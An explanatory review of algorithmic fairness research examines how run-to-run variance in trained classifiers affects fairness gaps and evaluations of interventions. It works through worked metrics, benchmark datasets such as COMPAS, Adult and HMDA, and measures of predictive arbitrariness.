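# Do algorithmic fairness interventions still help once arbitrary predictions are accounted for?

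## Fairness metrics, fairness interventions and run-to-run variance

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently, usually racial groups or the sexes, and how to reduce the differences. The decisions typically rely on a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years. Researchers have proposed many fairness interventions, which are changes to the data, the training or the decision thresholds meant to shrink a gap between groups. They test them mostly on a few public datasets, often with only a few trained models per dataset. Testing so few models is a problem because training the same kind of model again on slightly different data can change the size of the gap and reverse the prediction for many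 individuals.

### From a score to a decision

A binary classifier consists of a score and a threshold. The model computes a score for each person, such as the estimated probability that a loan applicant will repay, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches the threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses credit scores as its example. With a higher threshold, the lender makes fewer loans to people who will default but also refuses more people who would have repaid.

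The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If the score is a reliable probability of repayment, the threshold that minimizes expected cost is the cost of a bad loan divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly refusing a good one. A lender who loses three times as much on a default as on a missed customer should therefore approve only applicants who score above 3/(3+1), or 0.75. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which treats both mistakes as equally costly. Wherever the threshold is set, somebody will score just above it, and a slightly different model may place that person just below it.

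### Three metrics on one table

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and suppose it later becomes known who would have repaid. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 8 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 30 | 54 |
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 60% | 40% |
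| Approval rate | 58% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. In symbols, P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) must be the same for every group a, where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. This lender violates it, with approval rates that differ by 20 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Formally, P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) must not depend on a, where Y is the true outcome. Here the lender approves 48 of the 60 people who would repay in one group and 32 of the 40 in the other. Both rates are 80%, so the lender passes. The false negative rate, the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses, is 20% in both groups.

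Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which means approving people who would default at the same rate in both groups. The lender doesn't meet this requirement, because it approves 10 of 40 such applicants in Group A and 6 of 60 in Group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. It could close the gap by approving nine more defaulters in Group B, but this would make its predictions worse. Approval rates would still differ, at 58% in Group A and 47% in Group B, because the groups' base rates differ.

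Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity for this reason. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other, which would violate parity. A lender could also satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. However, statistical parity doesn't use recorded outcomes, which is an advantage when there is reason to distrust them, because equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on those outcomes being accurate.

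Equalized odds involves two gaps, which papers combine into one number in different ways. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) averages them, which would give 7.5 points for the lender above. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) takes the larger one, which would give 15. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper combines the gaps.

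In criminal justice a positive prediction counts against the person, so a false positive does harm. The best-known example is COMPAS, Northpointe's (now Equivant's) score for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants with no later arrest as higher risk, against 23% of white ones. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white and 28% of black defendants as lower risk, figures that *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) repeats. By ProPublica's figures, COMPAS violated both conditions of equalized odds, because its false positive and false negative rates both differed by race.

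Interventions against such gaps fall into three types. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting examples, and then trains an ordinary model on it. In-processing changes the training algorithm to optimize accuracy under a fairness constraint. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group.

### The benchmark datasets

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counted the datasets used in more than 500 articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult appeared 118 times, COMPAS 81 times and German Credit 35 times, while over a hundred other datasets appeared once each. These three have remained common. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that Adult and German Credit were the most used, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the field's reliance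 on all three, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses COMPAS as its case study.

The table lists the main benchmarks as Cooper and colleagues used them, because much of the later argument depends on their results.

| Dataset | Cases | Label | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,167 | New arrest within two years | Race |
| Old Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 (1994) | Sex |
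| South German Credit | 690 of 1,000 | Borrower kept to the contract | Sex |
| New Adult, Income (California) | 195,665 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| New Adult, Employment (California) | 378,817 | Has a job | Sex, race |
| New Adult, Public Coverage (California) | 138,554 | Has public health insurance | Sex, race |
| HMDA, New York 2017 | 244,107 | Lender granted the mortgage | Sex, race, ethnicity |
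| HMDA, Texas 2017 | 576,978 | Lender granted the mortgage | Sex, race, ethnicity |

The COMPAS dataset is ProPublica's file on defendants from Broward County, Florida. Most researchers who use it train new models to predict who will be arrested again, rather than auditing Northpointe's score. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, explains why rearrest is a poor target. An arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what a person does, so the error in the label is related to race. The race column is also unreliable, because it treats Hispanic as a race and because officers elsewhere have recorded race inconsistently. The record can show a new arrest only for people who were not in detention, so the sample depends on earlier detention decisions.

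*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in ProPublica's two-year recidivism file. ProPublica meant to keep only defendants it could follow for two years, but it also kept anyone rearrested within two years of screening, however late the screening date. The file therefore includes 998 recidivists who should have been left out, which raises its two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Removing them does not change the false positive rate of Northpointe's score, which depends only on people with no new arrest, and barely changes the false negative rate, so ProPublica's comparison of error rates still holds. However, a new model trained on the uncorrected file learns from too many recidivists.

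Old Adult comes from a 1994 census survey, and its weakness is its $50,000 income threshold. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in that year, but the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women. A model that predicts "below" for every woman is therefore right almost nine times in ten. Logistic regression, a simple standard model, reached 92.7% accuracy on women and 85% overall, the reverse of the usual pattern in which models do worse on disadvantaged groups. Moving the threshold changed the gaps between groups and the effect of interventions on accuracy. Achieving parity reduced accuracy far more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. A high threshold also leaves few positive cases, which makes estimates of equal opportunity too imprecise to rank the methods.

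German Credit has more serious problems. It holds 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, with bad loans heavily oversampled, and includes only people the bank had already lent to. The corrected edition, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns that sex cannot be recovered from the data, because single men share a code with women who are not single. Fabris and colleagues found papers that kept using the column as sex for years after the error was public. Cooper and colleagues dropped everyone with the shared code, which reduced the 1,000 cases to 690. This removes the ambiguity but creates a problem they do not discuss. The women who remain are essentially single and the men are not, so any gap between the sexes may just as well be a gap between single and married people.

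Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey in which participation is mandatory. Their software package is called Folktables, and its datasets are also known as New Adult. It offers five tasks (the three in the table, plus moving house and commuting time), each available for every US state and for the years 2014 to 2018. Nationwide, the 2018 income task alone has 1,664,500 cases. Size and age are no longer problems, but some of the old problems remain. The income task keeps the $50,000 cutoff so that it can stand in for Adult, though other cutoffs are available. On the moving-house task, logistic regression is right 73.7% of the time and a constant answer 73.6%, so an intervention has little predictive skill to damage or redistribute. The effect of an intervention also varies a good deal from state to state.

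The mortgage data come from reports required by the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Cooper and colleagues cleaned over 140 million records from 2007 to 2017 and published tools for using them. To get a yes-or-no label, they discarded withdrawn applications and loans bought by another institution, and they counted files closed for incompleteness as rejections. They also removed records with missing group information. A larger problem is that the label records lenders' decisions, and the data don't show who would have repaid. A "false negative" is therefore an applicant whom the model rejects and a lender accepted. If lenders discriminated in 2017, a model can reproduce that discrimination and still satisfy equalized odds, provided its error rates in predicting their decisions are the same for each group.

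### What changes from run to run

A run here is one training of a model, with its own data sample and random seed. The training sample is the most obvious thing that can differ between runs. A researcher who randomly splits a dataset into training and test sets could have drawn a different split, and the dataset itself could have included different people from the population. Cooper and colleagues isolate this source of variance by holding the test set fixed, resampling the training set many times, and avoiding training methods that add randomness of their own.

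If the test set changes too, it adds a second source of random variation. For example, if a test set has 50 good borrowers in each of two groups, and a model wrongly refuses 20% of both in the long run, the standard error of the measured gap is the square root of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 50, or 8 percentage points. A measured gap of that size would not be unusual for a model with no long-run gap, and a test set drawn from the 690 German cases is not much larger than the one in this example.

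Neural networks add further randomness through the seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Ganesh and colleagues separated these two effects by training small networks on the Folktables income task, 50 times under each condition. The equalized-odds gap varied little when only the starting weights changed, but when only the order changed, it varied as widely as when both did. Overall performance varied much less than the gap. Three established interventions, including reweighting, did not remove the variation. Ganesh and colleagues attribute it to under-represented groups, whose predictions respond most to the last few batches of data.

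Training with the same data, seed and data order may still produce a different model on another machine. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can differ between graphics processors. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes models that end up with similar accuracy but very different predictions for this reason. In the facial recognition experiments of *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023), accuracy stayed fairly stable across hardware for majority groups but varied for minority groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines a related case in which the model isn't retrained and only the arithmetic that produces the score changes.

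Not all studies have found fairness gaps to be unstable. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) tested a range of fair-classification methods on ten random splits of Adult and described the variance in accuracy and fairness as low, with similar results on its other datasets. Low variance is unsurprising on Adult, where a test set made up of a third of the data still contains over 10,000 people. Whether variance counts as low also depends on the size of the gap. A spread of three points either way matters little for a gap of 20 points, but it is as large as a gap of three. A metric averaged over thousands of people can also stay stable while the predictions for many of them change.

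### The usual experiment

*Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) describes a typical procedure. The researchers randomly split a dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing, then train an ordinary model to measure the baseline gap, which is the difference between groups before any intervention. They then apply an intervention to the training data, train again, and compare fairness and accuracy on the test set. They repeat this with ten seeds and use a significance test to check whether the results differ. The intervention counts as a success if the gap has shrunk and accuracy has not fallen far.

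Simson and colleagues ran a much broader version of this experiment, testing seven interventions and an unmodified baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They trained each method on each combination with five different seeds and splits, for a total of 5,440 models. In many cases the intervention changed a score by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no method was consistently best.

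Even with this breadth, any single comparison can be unreliable because the fairness gap varies between runs. Suppose the baseline gap averages two points over all possible runs but varies by several points from one run to the next. A researcher who happens to see an eight-point gap may try to correct it, but the next run would probably show a smaller gap without any intervention. Ten repetitions help, though less than ten independent samples would, because the splits all draw on the same people and overlap heavily. According to Cooper and colleagues, most of the literature relies on individual models chosen with a handful of seeds.

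From their own experiments, which used far more runs, they concluded that most benchmarks are close to fair before any intervention. If that is right, many interventions reported as successful may have removed gaps that would have shrunk with more runs, without fixing the arbitrary predictions that would often flip if someone ran the same procedure again. It is therefore important to know how much of the baseline gap persists across runs, whether fairness interventions shrink that persistent part, and what happens to individual people's predictions when they do.

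## Measuring how arbitrary each prediction is

Two models with the same error rate can be wrong about different people, so error rates don't measure how many people would get a different prediction if the model were trained again. Measuring that requires running the same training procedure many times and testing every resulting model on the same people.

### Counting votes across runs

Researchers usually have only one dataset, so they cannot draw a fresh sample from the population for each run. Cooper and colleagues use the bootstrap instead, a standard statistical method that simulates new samples by resampling the one available. Their procedure works as follows:

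1. Set aside a test set, usually 20% to 30% of the data, and leave it unchanged.
2. From the remaining n cases, draw n at random with replacement. Some cases will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Train a model on this resample, with the same settings every time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B models. Cooper and colleagues typically use 101.
5. For each person in the test set, count the models that predict 0 (B₀) and the models that predict 1 (B₁).

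Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, make the same prediction for a given person. There are B(B − 1) ways to pick one model and then a different one, and in 2·B₀·B₁ of them the two models disagree. This gives:

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models there are 10,100 such pairs, and the formula produces these values:

| Votes | Disagreeing pairs | Self-consistency |
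|---|---|---|
| 101 to 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 96 to 5 | 960 | 0.90 |
| 91 to 10 | 1,820 | 0.82 |
| 87 to 14 | 2,436 | 0.76 |
| 86 to 15 | 2,580 | 0.74 |
| 76 to 25 | 3,800 | 0.62 |
| 51 to 50 | 5,100 | 0.495 |

Self-consistency starts near 0.5 because about half the pairs of models still agree when the vote is evenly split. This makes the scale easy to misread. If three-quarters of the models agree, self-consistency is only 0.62. Cooper and colleagues use 0.75 as an example of a minimum below which a prediction is too arbitrary to use. To reach it, at least 87 of the 101 models must vote the same way.

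A count of 101 votes has some sampling error. If 85% of all possible models would agree about a person, that person is almost exactly at the floor. The count would typically range from about 82 to 89 votes from one set of 101 models to the next, so the same person could land on either side of the floor. The share of a test set that falls below the floor is steadier. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the standard deviation of that share across ten test sets was at most about two percentage points on both COMPAS and Old Adult.

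Some earlier work measured variance as disagreement with the majority vote. Cooper and colleagues object that the majority can itself be arbitrary, since two more models could reverse a vote of 51 to 50. Comparing pairs of models requires no reference prediction. The formula also leaves out how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted, but the weights still affect the result indirectly because they determine the threshold and therefore who is close to it.

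### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Self-consistency is calculated from the models' predictions alone, unlike error rates, which also depend on the recorded labels and inherit any bias in them. The predictions can still be biased, however, because the models learned from those same labels and may all have learned the same distortion.

Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy either. When the models split evenly on a person, about half of them are wrong whatever the label is, but when they all agree, they could all be right or all be wrong. For example, a model that approves everybody is perfectly self-consistent even though it has learned nothing from the data. Cooper and colleagues found that among COMPAS defendants with a self-consistency of at least 0.75, the majority vote of their random forests was still wrong for 23% to 24%. They suggest that consistent errors concentrated in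 one group might be a sign of biased labels, but they did not test this.

Calibration is a different kind of confidence from self-consistency. A lender's score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 go on to repay. Calibration describes one model's scores over many people, so two calibrated models can give the same applicant 0.4 and 0.6 and reach opposite decisions. Conversely, if 101 models all give an applicant 0.9 and only 60% of such applicants repay, the models are badly calibrated for these people but entirely self-consistent.

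### Results on COMPAS and Old Adult

The best-known results come from random forests trained by Cooper and colleagues (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2024). On COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so choosing one forest to use for these defendants would be much like tossing a coin. The distribution of self-consistency was almost identical for white and non-white defendants.

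Predictions on Old Adult were more stable, with most people above 0.9, but about 28% of men fell below 0.75, compared with 11% of women. The $50,000 income threshold probably explains part of this difference, because a model can safely predict "below" for most women, while more men, the higher-income group, are close enough to the decision threshold for a new training sample to change the result.

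A comparison at 0.75 uses only one point on the self-consistency scale, so Cooper and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance to compare groups across the whole scale. For every level of self-consistency, they calculate the share of each group at or below that level, which gives one rising curve per group. The distance is the area between the two curves. They approximate it by averaging the gap between the curves over the 51 values that self-consistency can take with 101 models. The distance was 0.007 for COMPAS, an average gap of 0.7 percentage points, and 0.127 for Old Adult, an average gap of 12.7 points.

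Because 23 of the 51 possible values lie below 0.6, the average gives extra weight to differences among the least stable predictions and is not on the same scale as a distance calculated as an area. The distance is never negative, so it does not show which group has the less stable predictions. It also does not measure the overall level of arbitrariness. COMPAS, for example, has a distance near zero because its predictions are about equally unstable for both groups.

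### Ambiguity

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) define a worst-case measure called ambiguity, which is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would reverse. A competing model is any model of the same type whose error rate is within a set margin of the best one's. They search for these models directly instead of retraining on new samples. For each person, they look for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction, then check whether its error rate is within the margin.

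With a margin of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% on COMPAS. Across eight datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Switching to any single alternative model could change at most 17% of predictions on COMPAS, which they call discrepancy. This is lower than the ambiguity because different people's predictions may need different models to reverse them. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extend both measures to risk scores. Researchers must then decide how far apart two scores must be to count as conflicting, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a court.

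Ambiguity counts a person whenever any model disagrees with the others, regardless of how many do. If 100 models predict one outcome and one predicts the other, the person counts as ambiguous, although self-consistency is 0.98. Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that ambiguity can reach 100% even when every model is accurate and equally accurate for each group. For instance, if 20 models were each wrong about a different 5% of people, then for each person, one model would disagree with the other 19. Ambiguity would be 100%, although everyone's self-consistency would be 0.9.

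Ambiguity is still the better measure for some purposes. A defendant who wants to contest a prediction may care whether any equally defensible model would have given a different one, even if most would not. Marx and colleagues argue that people in this position should have a say in which model is chosen.

### The standard deviation of scores

Self-consistency and ambiguity both start from yes-or-no predictions. Long and colleagues also measure how much a person's score varies before anyone applies a threshold. If m models give a person the scores f₁ to fₘ, with an average of f̄, the standard deviation is:

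s = √( Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² / (m − 1) )

They then look at the distribution of s over the whole dataset, which can reveal a minority with very unstable scores that an average would hide. For scores between 0 and 1, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.5, which occurs when half the models give a score of 0 and the other half give 1. In their example of a system that screens résumés, a tenth of applicants have a standard deviation that high, so whether they get an interview depends on which model the employer happens to use.

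The standard deviation of scores is closely related to self-consistency. Applied to votes of 0 and 1 instead of scores, the formula gives s² = B₀·B₁/(B(B − 1)), so self-consistency equals 1 − 2s². Unlike self-consistency, the standard deviation of scores does not depend on the decision threshold. Suppose half the models give one applicant a score of 0.48 and half give 0.52. The standard deviation is only 0.02, but with a threshold of 0.5 the models split evenly on the decision. Another applicant gets 0.75 from half the models and 0.95 from the others. The standard deviation is five times as large, but every model approves the loan.

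The standard deviation is therefore most useful when the threshold isn't settled, or when an official sees the score and may treat 0.75 differently from 0.95. When the system decides automatically, self-consistency is closer to what the person affected experiences.

### The choice of models to compare

All these measures depend on which models the researcher compares. The table shows the share of test cases with self-consistency below 0.75 for three common types of model in Cooper and colleagues' experiments.

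| Dataset and group | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 23.2% | 53.9% | 62.3% |
| COMPAS, white | 22.1% | 53.6% | 64.2% |
| Old Adult, women | 1.8% | 11.2% | 18.2% |
| Old Adult, men | 4.4% | 28.4% | 37.7% |
| HMDA New York, non-white | 2.0% | 35.6% | 47.1% |
| HMDA New York, white | 1.9% | 29.3% | 40.9% |

Half the COMPAS predictions were unstable with random forests, but less than a quarter were with logistic regression, so the instability depends on the model and is not a fixed property of the defendants. The individual logistic regression models also had the lowest average error in all six rows, so the added stability did not reduce accuracy. Predictions can be unstable even with a large dataset. In the New York mortgage data, about three in ten white applicants and more than a third of non-white applicants fell below 0.75 with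 random forests.

The mortgage results also qualify Cooper and colleagues' conclusion that arbitrariness rarely differs between groups. With random forests, non-white applicants in New York were six percentage points more likely than white applicants to fall below the floor. In Texas, Hispanic applicants were six points more likely than non-Hispanic applicants to do so. These differences are much smaller than the one between men and women on Old Adult, but far larger than the variation between test sets. With logistic regression, the difference in New York almost disappears.

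How arbitrary a prediction appears also depends on what varies between training runs. Cooper and colleagues change the training sample and keep the settings fixed, while Long and colleagues keep the data fixed and change the random seed. For logistic regression with a deterministic training algorithm, a new seed changes nothing, so a test that varied only the seed would give everyone a self-consistency of 1. For a neural network, resampling with a fixed seed would miss much of the effect of data order that Ganesh and colleagues measured. Neither approach covers the analyst's decisions, such as how to prepare the data. *Same Model, Different People* treats these decisions as a separate source of variation, which researchers study by repeating the analysis under many different choices, a method called "multiverse" analysis.

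A narrow search can also make predictions look less arbitrary than they are, so low ambiguity across a limited set of models is weak evidence that predictions are stable. When Marx and colleagues replaced their exhaustive search with 1,100 logistic regression models that differed only in regularization (a penalty on large coefficients), ambiguity on COMPAS fell from 44% to 10%.

Comparisons between groups can also differ between studies. Marx and colleagues predicted violent rearrest on the COMPAS data and found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. Cooper and colleagues found almost no racial difference in self-consistency on COMPAS. The two studies used different labels, models and measures, so their results don't contradict each other. But a small Wasserstein distance on COMPAS does not show that every reasonable way of choosing a model affects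 the groups equally.

More recent work suggests that arbitrariness can be fairly limited even when many good models exist. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which has used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring models with nearly equal training performance and measured self-consistency across this fixed set. For people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models made the same prediction 91% of the time on average, and all 78 did so for nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements involved people close to the threshold, although the models weighted the same factors quite differently.

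Singh and Castillo also derive the minimum average self-consistency possible for a given error rate. With many models and an average error rate of e, the minimum is close to 1 − 2e(1 − e), reached when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over different people. For 78 models that are wrong 35% of the time, it is about 54%. The observed 91% is much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

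Singh and Castillo suggest that their constraints may have increased agreement between the models. They required every model to lower a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, and they kept only models with similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. But all 78 models learned from the same training data, so the 91% figure doesn't reflect the variation between training samples that Cooper and colleagues measured. Agreement would probably be lower if each model had learned from a different sample of prisoners.

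## Measuring the gap between groups before any intervention

A fairness intervention is supposed to shrink the gap between groups, so testing one requires knowing how large the gap is without it. A single run gives a poor estimate of the gap, and even an average over many runs can mislead if it ignores which group is worse off in each run.

### The average gap and the typical gap

A lender's model might refuse more good borrowers from Group B in some runs and more from Group A in others. If gaps against Group B count as positive and gaps against Group A as negative, the average gap is the mean of these signed numbers, so opposite gaps cancel. The typical gap avoids this cancellation by averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of which group they disadvantage.

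The two can be far apart. If the gaps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

typical gap = σ√(2/π) · e^(−μ²/2σ²) + μ(1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With an average gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5, the first term is 3.7 and the second is 0.6, so the typical gap is 4.3 points. About 36% of runs have a gap larger than 5 points. The table gives the same calculation for other average gaps, with the standard deviation kept at 5.

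| Average gap | Typical gap | Runs with a gap above 5 points | Runs with a gap in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 32% | (no direction) |
| 2 | 4.3 | 36% | 34% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 52% | 16% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 84% | 2% |

Whether researchers average the signed gaps or their sizes hardly matters when the average gap is large, but it matters a great deal when the average gap is small. A training procedure that favors neither group still has an average gap size of 4.0 points, close to the 4.3 points for a procedure with an average signed gap of 2. More runs don't bring these average sizes closer to the signed averages of 0 and 2. They do make the average signed gap more precise, reducing its standard error from 1.6 points with ten independent runs to 0.5 with a hundred.

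*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows mathematically that several common measures of disparity, including some in open-source fairness software, overstate the true differences between groups in this way. According to the paper, model builders may therefore give up more accuracy than necessary to remove gaps that are partly noise. When disparity is measured as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, the overstatement grows with the number of groups. If every group has the same true error rate and each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured gap averages 2.3 points for two groups and 5.1 for six.

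### How an intervention that does nothing can appear to work

For the same lender, the gap averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a researcher trains an ordinary model, happens to get a 10-point gap against Group B, applies an intervention that has no effect, and trains again. The second gap is another draw from the same distribution, so it averages 2 points, and the intervention appears on average to have removed 8. If the researcher reports only the size of the gap, not its direction, the second figure averages 4.3 points and the apparent gain is 5.7. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

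Only about one run in eighteen produces a gap of 10 points or more against Group B, but selection makes starting from a gap that large much more likely. The largest of ten gaps averages 9.7 points. A researcher who goes ahead only when the baseline gap against Group B exceeds 5 points will start from an average of 8.1 points and then see the gap fall by about 6. Researchers can favor models with large gaps without being dishonest, since a small gap leaves an intervention little to fix.

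As a control, the researcher retrains the unmodified model as many times as the modified one, with the same splits and seeds, and compares the average gaps. Post-processing needs slightly different treatment because it adjusts a model that is already trained, so retraining can't be what shrinks the gap. But choosing a model with an unusually large gap would still exaggerate how much the method helps a typical model.

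Recent studies differ in how many runs they average. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses three random seeds, while *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applies each method to 20 random splits. If the standard deviation across runs is 5 points, the average of three independent runs has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the average of 20 has a standard error of 1.1. The actual standard error for the 20 splits is larger because they share data.

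### The average gap on COMPAS and German Credit

While studying arbitrary predictions, Cooper and colleagues found that, on average, their models made errors at nearly the same rate for each group on COMPAS and German Credit before any intervention. They first assumed they had made a mistake, so they looked at the individual models behind the averages.

For COMPAS, the researchers trained 100,100 logistic regression models, 1,001 on each of 100 random splits. They calculated what they call false positive and false negative rates by dividing each type of error by the total number of people in the group, so the table lists them as shares. The next section covers how much this choice of denominator matters.

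| | Non-white | White | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 33.3% (± 1.0) | 33.2% (± 1.4) | 0.1 |
| False positive share | 14.8% (± 1.1) | 12.5% (± 1.3) | 2.3 |
| False negative share | 18.5% (± 1.2) | 20.7% (± 1.6) | −2.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Total error is nearly equal for the two groups, but non-white defendants have more false alarms and white defendants have more missed rearrests. ProPublica reported the same pattern for Northpointe's score, with much larger gaps.

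Individual models had gaps in both directions, but the gaps skewed towards more false positives for non-white defendants. Large gaps were rarer than small ones. Researchers often choose which model to post-process by its accuracy, so Cooper and colleagues also examined the 100 models with the lowest error. On average, these were closer to parity than the full set, so choosing the most accurate model would not by itself produce a large baseline gap.

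The random forests varied more visibly. Among 1,010 of them, the average gap in false positive rates was 2.0 points. The most extreme forest wrongly flagged 20.1% of non-white defendants and 10.1% of white ones, a gap of 10 points. The most extreme in the other direction wrongly flagged 17.4% of non-white defendants and 21.2% of white ones, a gap of nearly 4 points. Yet the two forests had similar total errors, 36.9% and 36.0%, so a researcher comparing their accuracy would have had little warning of this difference.

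These extremes are possible but rare. The third-largest false positive gap against non-white defendants was 8.0 points, so only a few of the 1,010 forests reached that level. A researcher who trained five forests would be very unlikely to get one of them. Run-to-run variance can therefore explain a published COMPAS gap of 4 or 5 points much more easily than one of 10 or 20.

This weakens one of Cooper and colleagues' arguments, that their low figures don't fit the much larger violations in the literature, particularly ProPublica's. ProPublica audited Northpointe's score rather than training its own models, and it divided false positives by the number of defendants with no new arrest. Its 22-point gap is not evidence that a lucky or unlucky training run misled anyone.

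German Credit is far noisier. Cooper and colleagues trained 1,001,000 random forests on it, 1,001 on each of 1,000 splits, before the estimates settled. The average false positive share was 18.3% for women and 17.1% for men, and the false negative share was 10.5% for women and 10.8% for men. They describe this as statistical equality but say the dataset is too small to generalize from reliably.

The gap in false positive share between women and men can vary widely from one split of the data to another. The standard deviation of the share was 7.2 points for women and 2.9 for men. If the two vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of √(7.2² + 2.9²), or 7.8 points, around an average of only 1.2. The typical gap is then about 6 points, so a researcher using one split could easily report a sizable gap in either direction. The average could also be wrong, because all million models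 were trained and tested on the same 690 borrowers. The result is compatible with equal treatment, but also with a persistent gap of several points in the wider population.

### The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair

From these results and similar ones on larger datasets, Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair before any intervention, once arbitrariness is taken into account, and that fairness methods are "often empirically unnecessary to improve fairness". Part of their evidence comes from ensembles, which combine several models into one prediction and can decline to predict for people on whom the models disagree too much, but much of it is already in the baseline figures. The table shows the average gaps for single models in percentage points, without their direction.

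| Task and groups | Logistic regression: false positive / false negative share | Random forest: false positive / false negative share |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 2.1 / 2.4 | 2.0 / 0.9 |
| South German Credit, sex | 0.7 / 1.6 | 2.5 / 0.2 |
| Taiwan Credit, sex | 0.7 / 2.4 | 1.0 / 1.7 |
| Old Adult, sex | 4.7 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 6.3 |
| New Adult Income, sex | 4.0 / 4.9 | 1.4 / 2.8 |
| New Adult Income, race | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
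| New Adult Employment, sex | 8.1 / 3.1 | 6.0 / 1.2 |
| New Adult Employment, race | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 0.8 |
| New Adult Public Coverage, sex | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
| HMDA Texas, ethnicity | 0.6 / 4.0 | 1.7 / 1.7 |
| HMDA Texas, race | 1.1 / 1.2 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| HMDA Texas, sex | 0.4 / 1.4 | 0.3 / 0.7 |

(Taiwan Credit is a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. The COMPAS figures come from ten splits and differ slightly from the larger experiment above.)

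Most of these gaps are small. Cooper and colleagues describe Old Adult and New Adult Employment, both split by sex, as two of the only tasks with gaps above 3 points. In the Employment task, logistic regression wrongly predicts employment for 20.1% of women and 12.0% of men.

However, with logistic regression, the gap exceeds 3 points on at least two more tasks: New Adult Income by sex and the Texas mortgage data by ethnicity. In the Texas data, the model wrongly predicts a refusal for 11.9% of Hispanic applicants and 7.9% of non-Hispanic ones. Both gaps fall below 3 points with random forests, so the number of exceptions depends on the type of model. Also including gaps in total error adds more exceptions, because Taiwan Credit and the New York mortgage data by race then exceed 3 points for some models.

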